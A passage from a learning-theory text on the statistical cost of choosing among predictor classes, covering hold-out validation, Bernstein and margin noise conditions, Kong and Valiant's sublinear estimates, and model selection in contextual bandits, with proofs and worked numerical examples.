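The reverse order works in Hanneke and Moran's *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) because the gap is fixed. They study how fast the excess risk over the best predictor in a class falls as n grows and the distribution stays fixed, so the constants may depend on the distribution. For many infinite classes, the best rate a learner can guarantee is o(n^(−1/2)), meaning that the excess risk times √n tends to zero.

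Their learner achieves this rate for every class that does not "shatter an infinite VCL tree". Such a tree consists of ever larger sets of points, with one branch for every way of labeling each set. A class shatters the tree if, for each finite path down it, some predictor in the class fits all the labels on that path. No class of finite VC dimension can do this, and some classes of infinite VC dimension can't either, such as the non-decreasing 0/1-valued functions of several whole numbers. ERM may fail in a class of infinite VC dimension, so the learner first uses data to build smaller classes of finite VC dimension and then must choose among them.

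Suppose for now that the original class contains predictors with risk arbitrarily close to R_opt, and let h* be a best possible predictor that they approach. The learner splits the sample into four equal parts.

1. It divides the first part into batches of b examples, for every b from 1 to n/4, and builds one class from each batch.
2. It uses the second part to choose b.
3. It trains one predictor in each class for the chosen b, using the third part, and combines these predictors by majority vote.
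4. It uses the last part to compare the vote with a fallback predictor.

The learner builds a class from a batch using a procedure that Bousquet and colleagues devised in 2021 for noise-free labels. From b examples, the procedure produces a rule that assigns one forbidden labeling to any k distinct inputs, where k is at most b. The new class contains every partial function that labels finitely many inputs, is undefined elsewhere, and avoids the forbidden labelings. No k inputs can receive all possible labelings, so the VC dimension is at most b − 1.

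The procedure needs the labels that h* would give, but with noise the observed labels may differ from these. The learner therefore runs it on all 2^b possible labelings of the batch, one of which must agree with h*, and takes the union of the resulting classes. The union has VC dimension at most 5b. Each of the 2^b classes gives at most (et/(b−1))^(b−1) labelings of t points, so when t exceeds 5b, the union gives fewer than 2^t labelings and cannot shatter the points.

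A class is good if, on any sample, it almost surely allows a labeling that gives every input its more likely label. A batch of some size b*, which depends on the unknown distribution, yields a good class with probability above 99%. Smaller batches may yield classes that don't allow such a labeling, while larger ones yield classes with needlessly high VC dimension, which slows training.

### How the corrected errors choose the batch size

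For each class, the learner finds the lowest error on the second part of any labeling that the class allows. A class built from b examples passes if this error is at most

(lowest error of the other class) + 8 √(b′ ln n / n)

for every class built from a larger number b′ of examples. The learner chooses the smallest b for which at least 90% of the classes pass.

The correction comes from a union bound over labelings, in a simpler form than the one above. Hanneke and Moran treat the n/4 inputs in the second part as known, so that only the labels are random. They compare the observed error of each labeling with its expected error given these inputs, and need no imaginary second sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by more than 4√(b ln n / n) with probability at most

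2 exp( −2 × (n/4) × 16 b ln n / n ) = 2n^(−8b).

A class of VC dimension at most 5b allows at most n^(5b) labelings, so the probability that any of them deviates this much is at most 2n^(−3b). These probabilities sum to at most 1/n over all batches and all batch sizes.

A good class built from b* examples allows a labeling with the lowest possible expected error, so its lowest observed error is at most that value plus 4√(b* ln n / n). A class built from b′ > b* examples cannot have an expected error below that value, so its lowest observed error is at least that value minus 4√(b′ ln n / n). The good class therefore passes the comparison between them. At least 90% of the classes built from b* examples are good, except with exponentially small probability, so the chosen b is at most b*.

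The last step is to rule out the values of b below b* that produce good classes with probability below 70%. For each such b, at least a fifth of the classes have a recurring defect. For some number m, in a fixed fraction of all blocks of m examples, every labeling that the class allows gives some input its clearly less likely label. These mistakes raise the class's lowest expected error over the whole second part above that of h* by at least a gap that does not depend on n. Once the gap exceeds 16√(b* ln n / n), the defective classes fail the comparison with good classes built from b* examples. At most 80% of the classes then pass, so the learner does not choose that b.

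### Why the correction does not slow the rate

The correction is of order √(ln n / n), which is larger than the final rate. The result would fail if the correction entered the excess risk, as it does in the general guarantee for the reverse order, but here it affects only which b the learner chooses. For large n, the learner chooses an unsuitable b with probability of order 1/n. Such a choice increases the risk by at most 1, so this step adds a term of order 1/n to the expected excess risk.

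The rest of the excess risk comes from training. Partial functions may be undefined on new inputs, so the learner pools the training inputs with the new input it has to label. It picks a labeling that the class allows on this pool, choosing one with the fewest errors on the first half of the training examples, and predicts the label that this labeling gives the new input. Hanneke and Moran prove that this method has expected excess risk o(n^(−1/2)) in a good class. Only finitely many values of b are left, so the rate holds for all of them together.

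For any suitable b, at least 60% of the classes are good, except with exponentially small probability. On any input where the majority vote disagrees with h*, at least a sixth of the predictors from good classes also disagree with h*. The excess risk of the vote is therefore at most six times the average excess risk of the predictors from good classes.

The final comparison handles the case in which no predictor in the original class has risk close to R_opt. The fallback is a learning rule whose risk converges to R_opt for every distribution, though perhaps slowly, so in this case it eventually beats the best predictor in the class by a fixed gap. The learner outputs the vote unless the vote's error on the last part exceeds the fallback's by more than √(32 ln n / n). This tolerance protects the rate because the learner keeps the vote whenever the vote has the lower risk, except with probability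 of order 1/n. Picking the lower of the two errors could replace the vote with a fallback that only looked better by luck, adding excess risk of order 1/√n.

These results are informative only for large samples. If b* = 10 and the gap is 0.1, n must be at least about 3.9 million for the gap to exceed 16√(b* ln n / n). At n = 10,000, the correction for b′ = 10 is 0.77, and almost any class would pass. The method also requires 2^b relabelings, which is infeasible for all but the smallest batches. The result establishes the best possible rate, but the learner is impractical as it stands.

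### Estimating the error of the best linear predictor

In the methods so far, the learner searched a class for its lowest error and then corrected for the search. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) showed that the learner can avoid the search for linear predictors under squared loss. For this class, the lowest error is the part of the label's variance that no linear function of the d inputs can explain. Finding a nearly best linear function takes a number of examples proportional to d, but estimating the lowest error can take only about √d.

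In the simplest case, the inputs and the label y all have mean zero and variance 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with each other. The best linear function then has the coefficient vector β = E[yx] and explains a share ‖β‖² of the variance. For two independent examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the product y₁y₂(x₁·x₂) has expected value E[yx]·E[yx] = ‖β‖², so each pair of examples gives an unbiased estimate of the explained variance. Kong and Valiant average this product over all pairs and subtract the result from the average of y².

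When the labels are pure noise, unrelated to the inputs, the product for one pair has variance d. Different pairs are uncorrelated, and there are about n²/2 of them, so their average has a standard deviation of about √(2d)/n. With d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, that is 0.14, even though 1,000 examples are far too few to learn 10,000 coefficients. Estimating β by the average of yx and squaring its length would give about 10 instead of 0, because the noise in each of the 10,000 coordinates adds to the squared length. Least squares also fails, because it generally fits all 1,000 examples perfectly, as if the inputs explained all the variation in the labels.

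Their general theorem for uncorrelated inputs allows any relationship between inputs and label, provided that the fourth moments are bounded. With probability at least 1 − τ, the error of the estimate is of order

√(d + n) / (τ n).

No method can do much better when d is large. Reliably distinguishing labels that are pure noise from labels that a linear function explains almost entirely requires at least some constant times √d examples.

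If the learner knows the covariance matrix of correlated inputs, it can transform them into uncorrelated ones. Estimating the matrix accurately takes at least on the order of d examples, but these can be unlabelled. If the matrix is unknown and only the labelled examples are available, the learner needs more of them. When labels are a linear function plus independent noise, and the coefficients and input variances are bounded, Kong and Valiant's method needs about d^(1−√ε) examples, times a factor that depends on ε, to estimate the best error to within order ε. At ε = 0.01 the exponent is 0.9. They prove that this exponent is the best possible, and that without any bound on the coefficients and variances the number of examples must be proportional to d.

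The results for classification are much narrower. Kong and Valiant can estimate the error of the best linear classifier from about √d examples if the inputs are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and the two labels are equally common and follow a logistic model. With arbitrary label noise, it is NP-hard even to tell whether some linear classifier is right 99% of the time or none is right more than 51% of the time. So no efficient method can match the regression result for 0-1 loss in general.

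Such estimates can help researchers decide what data to collect. Kong and Valiant imagine researchers who want to predict a disease and have data on 20,000 genes for a few hundred patients. The researchers could estimate how well a linear predictor would do with many more patients, make the same estimate for another kind of measurement, and collect more of whichever looks better. The formula for uncorrelated inputs suggests that a few hundred patients would be too few, since √(2d)/n is 0.67 for 300 patients. It falls to 0.10 for 2,000 patients, which is still only a tenth of the number of coefficients. Researchers who already have enough data to train both predictors can compare them by hold-out and gain little from the method.

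### Choosing a class when exploring has a price

In each of the T rounds of a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context, such as a description of a website visitor, picks one of several actions, such as which advertisement to show, and observes the loss of that action only. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context. The learner has to try actions that look bad to learn about them, and the losses from those trials count toward its regret.

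*Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) considers nested classes of linear functions that predict the loss from features of the context and action. The classes have dimensions d_1 < d_2 < …, and the true expected loss belongs to one of them. If the learner knew the smallest such class, of dimension d, it could achieve regret of order √(Td) over T rounds, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. If it doesn't know the class, it could train a predictor in each class and compare them, but training in a large class takes many random actions, which are wasted if a small class was right.

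Foster and colleagues test whether a larger class would help, without training in it. They estimate the average squared difference between the two classes' best predictions, which they call the square loss gap. The gap is zero if the smaller class contains the true loss function. If only the larger class contains it, the best policy from the smaller class loses per round at most the square root of the gap times a constant that depends on the number of actions.

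Their estimator averages over pairs of examples, as Kong and Valiant's does. With n random actions, its error is of order √d/n plus half the gap, where d is now the dimension of the larger class. Training in both classes and comparing the predictions gives an error of order d/n. Estimating each class's best error separately and subtracting would leave an error of order 1/√n, because each estimate would include the noise variance, which is not part of the gap.

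Besides linearity, the guarantee assumes that the features and noise have light tails and that no direction in feature space has a variance close to zero when averaged over actions. The estimator also requires the covariance matrix of the features. Obtaining it adds no regret, because the learner sees the features of all the actions in every round.

The algorithm, ModCB, starts in the smallest class. In round t it picks a random action with probability of order t^(−κ), and otherwise follows a bandit method that works even if the current class is wrong. It uses the random rounds to test the current class against every larger one, and moves to a larger class when any estimated gap is clearly above zero.

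The regret is easiest to follow with two classes when the larger one, of dimension d, is right. Random actions cost about T^(1−κ) in total. After t rounds the learner has about t^(1−κ) of them, so a gap that it has not yet detected is at most of order √d / t^(1−κ). The loss per round is at most of the order of its square root, which adds up over T rounds to

d^(1/4) T^((1+κ)/2).

Training within the classes adds √(Td). With κ = 1/3, the total is at most of order T^(2/3) d^(1/3). For T = 1,000,000 and d = 100, the loss from an undetected gap is T^(2/3) d^(1/4), or about 32,000, with constants set to 1. With the d/n estimator, the factor d^(1/4) becomes √d, which raises the loss to 100,000.

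With κ = 1/4, the regret is of order T^(3/4) + √(Td), which matches the rate for a known class once d is at least √T. With many classes, the regret would also grow with the position of the right class on the list. To avoid this, ModCB can, for each power of e, keep only the largest class whose dimension is below that power. This leaves at most about ln T classes and raises the dimension of the right class by no more than a constant factor.

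Foster and colleagues tested ModCB on an artificial problem with two actions and 1,000 features, of which only the first 10 mattered. Over 20 repetitions, it consistently had lower regret than LinUCB, a standard method that used all 1,000 features. On average it even beat a learner that knew the right dimension, because it sometimes stayed in a class that was too small but where it could learn a nearly optimal policy faster.

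Later work improved the estimates. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) compares two nested linear classes by estimating the value of the best policy. It still alternates between random actions and a bandit method, but its regret bound depends more favourably on the number of actions. It is unclear how far the approach extends beyond linear classes. *Open Problem* (2020) explains that a learner who knew the loss of the best policy could test any class by running a bandit method in it and checking whether the method fell short. However, the learner must estimate that loss with little exploration, which Foster and colleagues note is impossible for some classes, such as linear functions with few nonzero coefficients. Some extra regret is unavoidable in any case. Zhu (2023) proves in *Interactive Machine Learning* that not knowing the right class can raise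 regret by a polynomial factor, compared with a logarithmic one in supervised learning.

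## When the cost falls from order 1/√n to order 1/n

The bound of order √(ln K / n_v) on the excess risk from selection comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each validation error separately, which allows for the noisiest possible losses. But the hold-out choice depends only on the differences between validation errors, which can be much less noisy than the errors themselves.

### Good candidates rarely disagree

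If each label agrees with the best possible predictor with probability 0.6, even that predictor errs on 40% of inputs. Its validation error on 2,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.011.

Now take a candidate that disagrees with the best possible predictor on a fraction p of inputs. On those inputs it errs with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, so its excess risk is 0.2p. Only examples on which the two predictors disagree contribute to the difference between their validation errors, so the standard deviation of that difference is again at most √(p/n_v). For n_v = 2,000 this gives the following values.

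| Disagreement p | Excess risk | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

Hold-out will almost never select the candidate in the first row over the best possible predictor. It may well select the one in the third row, but that adds only 0.002 to the risk. The excess risk equals the standard deviation when 0.2p = √(p/n_v), which gives p = 25/n_v and an excess risk of 5/n_v. Hold-out rarely selects candidates with a much larger excess risk than this, so the excess risk due to selection is of order 1/n_v.

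Van der Laan (2026) gives the same argument in general form in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*. If the loss differences have standard deviation σ, the excess risk r of the winner is at most of order σ/√n. If σ² ≤ c r also holds for some constant c, then r is at most of order √(c r/n), which implies that r is at most of order c/n.

The argument requires small variance in the differences between losses, not in the losses themselves. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out that with noisy labels, a predictor can have small excess risk even though its loss varies a lot, as in the example above.

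### The Bernstein condition

Let h_opt be a best possible predictor. For any predictor h, let r(h) = R(h) − R_opt be its excess risk over h_opt, and let s(h)² be the average squared difference between the losses of h and h_opt on a fresh example. The Bernstein condition with exponent β, where β is between 0 and 1, holds if there is a constant B such that

s(h)² ≤ B r(h)^β

for every h that might be a candidate. As *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) notes, bounded losses always satisfy it with β = 0. A larger exponent is a stronger requirement, and *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) notes that the condition for one β implies it for every smaller one.

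For two-label classification with 0-1 loss, s(h)² is the probability that h and h_opt disagree, because their losses differ by 1 when they disagree and by 0 otherwise. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has a positive label. A disagreement at x raises the probability of error by |2η(x) − 1|, so r(h) is the average of this increase over all inputs, counting it as zero where h and h_opt agree. The condition therefore depends on how often η(x) is close to 1/2, and in this form it is called the margin condition.

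The simplest case has β = 1. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, assume that |2η(x) − 1| is at least some ρ > 0 at every input. Then r(h) is at least ρ times the probability of disagreement, so the condition holds with B = 1/ρ. The example above has ρ = 0.2.

For β = 1/2, let the inputs be uniform on [0,1] and let η(x) = x. The best predictor labels x positive when x > 1/2. A threshold at 1/2 + t disagrees with it on a fraction t of inputs, but because most of these labels are nearly fair coin flips, the excess risk is only t². The disagreement is therefore the square root of the excess risk. For any predictor, the disagreement is at most √2 times the square root of the excess risk, so B = √2.

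Other cases lie in between. If |2η(x) − 1| is below v with probability at most (Cv)^q for every v, then β = q/(1 + q). According to *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption*, this kind of limit on how often the two labels are nearly equally likely is equivalent to the margin condition.

For squared error with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, Massart and Nédélec's calculation shows that s(h)² ≤ 2r(h) whatever the noise, so β = 1 and B = 2. By a more general rule in van der Laan's guide, β = 1 whenever the excess risk is at least a constant times the squared distance between predictions, and the variance of the loss difference is at most a constant times that squared distance.

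### Blanchard and Massart's theorem

Blanchard and Massart prove that hold-out benefits from such a condition automatically. They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that r_k ≥ φ(s_k) for each of the K ≥ 2 candidates, where r_k = r(ĥ_k) and s_k = s(ĥ_k). The function φ is convex, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(x)/x² nondecreasing in x. Its conjugate φ*(y) is the largest value of xy − φ(x) over x ≥ 0.

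Their Theorem 1, applied with the training part treated as known, states that for every ε between 0 and 1 and every t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

r_k̂ ≤ ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) min r_k + ((ln K + t)/(1 − ε)) × ( (4/ε) φ*(1/√n_v) + 1/(3n_v) ).

The same bound holds for the expected value of r_k̂ with t replaced by 1.

### The proof

Blanchard and Massart call the proof "short and disarmingly simple". Let V_k be the validation error of ĥ_k minus that of h_opt. The learner cannot compute V_k, but subtracting the same number from every validation error leaves the ranking unchanged, so V_k̂ ≤ V_k*, where k* is the index of the best candidate. The mean of V_k is r_k. Adding and subtracting gives

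r_k̂ ≤ r_k* + [ (r_k̂ − r_k*) − (V_k̂ − V_k*) ].

The bracket is the amount by which the validation part flatters the winner relative to the best candidate.

**Bernstein's inequality.** For any fixed k, V_k − V_k* is an average of n_v independent loss differences between −1 and 1. The root mean square of one such difference is at most s_k + s_k*, by the triangle inequality. Bernstein's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−y),

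(r_k − r_k*) − (V_k − V_k*) ≤ √(2y/n_v) (s_k + s_k*) + y/(3n_v).

Hoeffding's inequality would have a constant in place of s_k + s_k*.

Setting y = ln K + t makes the failure probability for each candidate e^(−t)/K. By the union bound, the inequality then holds for all K candidates at once, including the selected one, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t).

**Absorbing the variance.** The definition of φ* implies ab ≤ φ(a) + φ*(b) for all nonnegative a and b. Taking a = √ε s_k and b = √(2y/(εn_v)) gives

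√(2y/n_v) s_k ≤ φ(√ε s_k) + φ*(√(2y/(εn_v))).

Since φ(x)/x² never decreases, φ(√ε s_k) is at most ε φ(s_k), which is at most ε r_k. The same property of φ implies that φ*(z)/z² never increases. Because y is at least ln 2, the factor 2y/ε exceeds 1, so the last term is at most (2y/ε) φ*(1/√n_v).

Applying this to both the winner and the best candidate turns the first inequality of the proof into

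r_k̂ ≤ r_k* + ε r_k̂ + ε r_k* + y ( (4/ε) φ*(1/√n_v) + 1/(3n_v) ).

Moving ε r_k̂ to the left and dividing by 1 − ε proves the theorem. For the version in expectation, we integrate the probability e^(−t) over t, which gives 1.

### The rate for each β

If the Bernstein condition holds with constants β > 0 and B, then φ(x) = (x²/B)^(1/β) satisfies the assumptions. Its conjugate is a constant times y^(2/(2−β)), and substituting y = 1/√n_v gives a remainder of order

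ln K × n_v^(−1/(2−β)).

For β = 1 this is ln K / n_v, and for β = 1/2 it is ln K / n_v^(2/3). As β approaches 0, the exponent on n_v approaches 1/2.

The learner does not need to know β, B or φ, which appear only in the proof. It picks the candidate with the lowest validation error, as before, and gets the rate that the distribution allows. A penalty is harder to choose because its right size depends on the noise. Blanchard and Massart describe penalties that adapt to the noise in classification as very difficult to design. The theoretical solutions they knew of contained unknown constants, some of which depended on the distribution.

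The bound with the faster rate multiplies the excess risk of the best candidate by (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). This factor is always above 1, and making it smaller increases the remainder.

### A worked case

Take classification with ρ = 0.2, K = 20 and ε = 1/2. Here φ(x) = 0.2x², so φ*(y) = y²/0.8 and φ*(1/√n_v) = 1.25/n_v. The theorem becomes

E r_k̂ ≤ 3 min r_k + 2 ln(20e) × (10 + 1/3) / n_v.

The remainder is about 83/n_v, or 0.041 for n_v = 2,000 and 0.0041 for n_v = 20,000. The earlier bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.082 for the smaller validation part and 0.026 for the larger one, but it holds with probability 0.95, while the theorem's remainder applies to the expectation. The table compares bounds of the same kind.

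| Bound | n_v = 2,000 | n_v = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem's remainder, in expectation | 0.041 | 0.0041 |
| Hoeffding, in expectation | 0.027 | 0.0087 |
| Theorem's remainder, with probability 0.95 | 0.062 | 0.0062 |
| Hoeffding, with probability 0.95 | 0.082 | 0.026 |

In expectation, the theorem's remainder is larger than the Hoeffding bound at 2,000 examples and about half as large at 20,000. The theorem's leading constant of 3 also adds twice the best candidate's excess risk to the bound on the selection cost. At n_v = 20,000, the theorem therefore gives the smaller bound in expectation only if the best candidate's excess risk is below 0.0023. If that excess risk is 0.05, the theorem bounds the selected candidate's excess risk by 0.154, while Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by 0.059.

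A smaller ε helps in such cases. The theorem holds for every ε, and ε plays no part in the procedure, so we can choose the value that gives the lowest bound. For β = 1, this bounds the selection cost by a quantity of order

√( min r_k × ln K / (ρ n_v) ) + ln K / (ρ n_v).

Mitchell and van de Geer (2009), in *General oracle inequalities for model selection*, prove a bound of the same form directly. Under this bound, the selection cost falls like 1/n_v only if the best candidate's excess risk falls that fast. If that excess risk falls like 1/√n, the selection cost falls like n^(−3/4), which is still of smaller order than the excess risk. If the excess risk stays above a positive constant, because no class comes close to the best possible predictor, the bound falls only like 1/√n_v.

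For β = 1/2, the constants are much worse. In the example with η(x) = x, the remainder for K = 20 and ε = 1/2 is 0.24 at n_v = 2,000 and 0.052 at n_v = 20,000. The Hoeffding bound in expectation remains smaller until n_v reaches about 900 million, so the theorem gives the rate here but no useful numbers.

### Selection and training speed up together

A fast selection rate would be of little use if training stayed slow, but the same condition also speeds up training. Massart and Nédélec consider a class of VC dimension d that contains the best possible predictor. When ρ > √(d/n), they show that the expected excess risk of ERM is at most of order

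(d/(ρn)) (1 + ln(nρ²/d)).

No learner can improve on this in the worst case by more than the logarithmic factor. For some classes, including linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, that factor is unavoidable as long as ρ is bounded away from 1.

If we ignore constants and the logarithm, training now adds d/(ρn_t) to the excess risk and selection adds ln K/(ρn_v). The two are equal when d = (n_t/n_v) ln K, as in the slow case, so the earlier break-even points still apply.

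The selection term and the estimation error of ERM also have the same order at intermediate values of the exponent β. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/(2−β)), up to logarithms, for ERM in classes with a fixed number of parameters, such as linear classifiers. Blanchard and Massart argue more generally that, when the two parts of the sample are of similar size, the standard bound on the estimation error of ERM is at least of order φ*(1/√n_v), and typically much larger because it also includes the complexity of the class. They conclude that the selection term is a true remainder except in "very pathological situations".

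### When the best candidate makes few errors

A second version of the theorem needs no assumption about the noise. Instead of h_opt, compare each candidate with an imaginary predictor that never errs. The loss difference is then the candidate's own loss. A 0-1 loss equals its square, so its average square is the risk R(ĥ_k), and the theorem applies with φ(x) = x². Let R be the lowest risk of any candidate. With the best choice of ε, the selection cost is at most of order

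√(R ln K / n_v) + ln K / n_v.

The following table gives the resulting bounds in expectation for K = 20, with all constants included.

| Best candidate's risk R | n_v = 2,000 | n_v = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Any R, by Hoeffding | 0.027 | 0.0087 |

When R is zero, a direct argument gives a better constant. A perfect candidate makes no validation errors, so the winner makes none either. A candidate with risk above u makes no errors on n_v examples with probability at most (1 − u)^(n_v), which is at most exp(−u n_v). By the union bound, the probability that at least one such candidate makes no errors is at most K exp(−u n_v). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's risk is at most ln(K/δ)/n_v. For K = 20, n_v = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.003, compared with 0.082 from Hoeffding's inequality.

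This is the right bound for the five Python programs of Singhal and colleagues. Hoeffding's inequality limited the excess risk from choosing among them to 0.35. If one of the five computes the rule exactly, this bound lowers the limit to 0.053, with δ divided as before.

The small-error version also removes a mismatch in the noise-free intervals problem with two segments. Training on 8,000 examples gave an error of about 0.002, but the selection term for 20 candidates, with constants set to 1, was 0.039. The small-error version gives 0.003 for R = 0.002, which is close to the error from training.

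Low risk and a noise margin are different advantages. Massart and Nédélec consider labels that disagree with the best predictor with probability 1/4 at every input. No predictor has a risk below 1/4, so small-error bounds fall only like 1/√n. But the noise margin ρ is 1/2, so bounds that use it fall like 1/n, up to logarithms. Noise slows learning most when η(x) can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

### Losses without an upper limit

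The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, which excludes ordinary regression with normally distributed noise. Without this bound, the Bernstein condition can fail even for squared error. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) describes a sequence of predictors whose excess risks stay bounded while the variances of their loss differences grow without limit. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) shows that for bounded losses the Bernstein condition is essentially equivalent to a requirement on only one tail of the loss difference. For unbounded losses the two are not equivalent, and fast rates are sometimes possible even when the Bernstein condition fails.

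Mitchell and van de Geer extend the hold-out guarantee to unbounded losses. If the loss differences have tails light enough for Bernstein's inequality, the remainder is of order (ln K / n_v)^(1/(2−β)). For β < 1, this grows more slowly with K than Blanchard and Massart's remainder.

They also allow heavier tails. For each example, take the largest deviation from its mean, over all candidates, of the loss difference from the best candidate. Suppose that this quantity exceeds u with probability at most (M/u)^q, for some q > 1. If β = 1, the remainder is then of order

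(ln K / n_v)^(1 − 1/q).

The exponent is 1/2 for q = 2, 3/4 for q = 4 and close to 1 for large q. In regression with squared error, it is enough for the noise and the largest prediction error over the candidates to have finite moments of order 2q.

The lower bound shows why heavy-tailed noise is harmful when the list of candidates is long. The validation inputs are fixed, the true function is 0, and the noise exceeds u in absolute value with probability (1 + u)^(−q). One candidate is the true function, and each of the others predicts 0 except at one validation input, where it predicts n_v^(1/(2q)). Such a candidate beats the true function if the noise at that input exceeds half the predicted value.

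With q = 4 and n_v = 2,000, the spikes have height 2.6, and each spiked candidate beats the true function with probability 0.018, so about 18 of the 999 do. The selected candidate's excess risk, averaged over the validation inputs, is n_v^(−3/4), or 0.0033. This is slightly below ln K / n_v, which is 0.0035, so heavy tails do little harm at this sample size. But n_v^(−3/4) falls more slowly than ln K / n_v as n_v grows, and it dominates for very large samples.

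Heavy-tailed noise matters less when the list of candidates is short. If the noise has a finite moment of order q and K is small compared with √n_v, the remainder for squared error at fixed inputs is of order K^(2/q)/n_v. For 20 candidates and q = 4, K^(2/q) is 4.5, while ln K is 3.0.

Mitchell and van de Geer also treat density estimation, where each candidate is a probability density and its loss is minus half the logarithm of its density at the observed point. This loss is large wherever a candidate puts too little probability. They therefore measure the winner by the squared Hellinger distance between its density and the true one, which cannot exceed 1, but still measure the best candidate by its expected excess loss. The remainder is of order ln K / n_v if the true density is at most a constant times the best candidate's. The leading constant is at least about 35.

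### Choosing among sets of features

Biau (2026), in *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube*, uses hold-out for a problem with a very long list. Each input consists of d yes-or-no features, and the true function depends on at most m of them, but the learner does not know which. It fits one predictor for every set of m features on half the sample and uses the other half to choose among them. Lemma B.6 covers the choice. It assumes that the true function and the predictions lie between 0 and 1, but the noise may be unbounded if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Then

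E r_k̂ ≤ 2 min r_k + C (σ² + 1) ln(eK) / n_v.

The proof is shorter than Blanchard and Massart's. Because of the factor 2 in the bound, only candidates with more than twice the best excess risk need to be ruled out. For any such candidate, r_k − r_k* is at least r_k/2. The average squared difference between its predictions and those of the best candidate is at most 2r_k + 2r_k*, and so at most 3r_k. The variance of the loss difference is therefore at most a constant times (σ² + 1)(r_k − r_k*), which is the Bernstein condition with β = 1. So the candidate has a lower average loss than the best one on the validation part with probability at most exp(−c n_v r_k / (σ² + 1)), for some constant c. A union bound over the candidates completes the proof.

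In the earlier example of choosing 10 variables out of 1,000 with 2,000 validation examples, the selection term √(ln K / n_v) was 0.16. The new term, ln K / n_v, is 0.027, with constants again set to 1. Biau shows that not knowing the relevant features doesn't change the rate as long as ln K / n is at most of the order of the error with known features. The constant C from the lemma's proof is 6,144, so the lemma is useful for rates rather than for numerical bounds.

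### Telling whether the condition holds

With squared error and bounded labels and predictions, no check is needed to know that the cost is of order 1/n. With 0-1 loss, the order depends on how often η(x) is close to 1/2, which a sample may not reveal. If no input appears twice, labels from fair coin flips, where η(x) = 1/2 everywhere, can look exactly like noise-free labels from a very complicated rule, where ρ = 1. Any check therefore needs extra data or assumptions.

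One way to estimate how common near-ties are is to have several annotators label the same inputs independently and measure the share of inputs on which they split almost evenly. A model's predicted probabilities are less reliable for this, because a prediction near 1/2 may come from the model having learned too little about the input rather than from noise in the label.

The learner can also use the validation part for a rough check of β, by comparing the gap between each candidate's validation error and the winner's with the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If candidates with half the gap have about half the disagreement, β is probably close to 1. If their disagreement is only about 30% lower, β is closer to 1/2. This check uses the winner in place of the best possible predictor, and small gaps are noisy. It also covers only the candidates at hand, and a margin condition may hold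 within one class but not across the whole list.

To compare two particular classifiers, the learner can count their disagreements instead of estimating β. Suppose two classifiers make 240 and 250 errors on 2,000 examples and disagree on 30 of them. The first is wrong on 10 of the 30 and the second on 20. The difference in error rate is 0.005, with a standard error of about √30/2,000 = 0.0027. Each error rate taken separately has a standard error of 0.007, which would make the difference look too small to detect.

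Formal tests of noise conditions exist for a few models. Goel (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, presents the first efficient algorithm for testing whether a training set fits a noise model. It covers linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, where the probability of a flipped label may vary with the input but stays below 1/2. Data from this model must pass the test, and whenever a data set passes, the learner outputs a classifier and certifies that it is close to optimal. A data set can pass even if the noise model is wrong, and the certificate is still valid. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies the same question for linear classifiers whose boundary need not pass through the origin. Most lists of candidates fall outside these models, but hold-out can still benefit from a favourable noise condition that nobody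 has verified.

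## What no rule that picks a class can achieve

Choosing by hold-out adds excess risk of order at most √(ln K / n_v), and the amount can be much smaller when the noise is favourable. A better way of comparing the candidates might reduce it further. To find out by how much, it is enough to study candidates that are fixed in advance. The learner then has nothing to train and can use all n examples for the comparison.

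### A coin that n examples cannot read

Suppose the label is independent of the input. It is positive with probability either 1/2 + g or 1/2 − g, and the learner does not know which. The two candidates are "always positive" and "always negative", and the wrong one has a risk 2g higher than the right one.

A selector is any rule that outputs one of the candidates. If it outputs "always positive" on a sample, it errs under the negative coin, which adds the sample's probability under that coin to the selector's total error. The other output adds the sample's probability under the positive coin. The total is smallest when the selector adds the smaller probability for every sample, which means picking the majority label. Hold-out follows this majority rule here, and no selector errs less often when averaged over the two coins. Randomizing doesn't help, because a weighted average of two numbers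 is never below the smaller one.

The share of positive labels has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The majority rule therefore errs with probability about Φ(−2g√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and its expected selection cost is

2g Φ(−2g√n).

This is largest at g = 0.38/√n, where it equals 0.17/√n. For n = 2,000, the coin then lands positive 50.84% or 49.16% of the time. On one of the two coins, every selector picks the wrong candidate with probability at least 0.23, so its expected excess risk is at least 0.0038. Telling the two coins apart with 99% reliability would take about 19,000 examples.

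Lecué (2011), in *Interplay between concentration, complexity and geometry in learning theory*, gives a similar example with risks of 1/2 − 1/√n and 1/2 + 1/√n. The probability that the candidate with the lowest observed error is the wrong one does not shrink as n grows. In both examples the bias depends on n. For a fixed coin, the chance of a wrong pick falls exponentially with n, but at every sample size some coin has a bias too small to detect reliably.

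### Many coins at once

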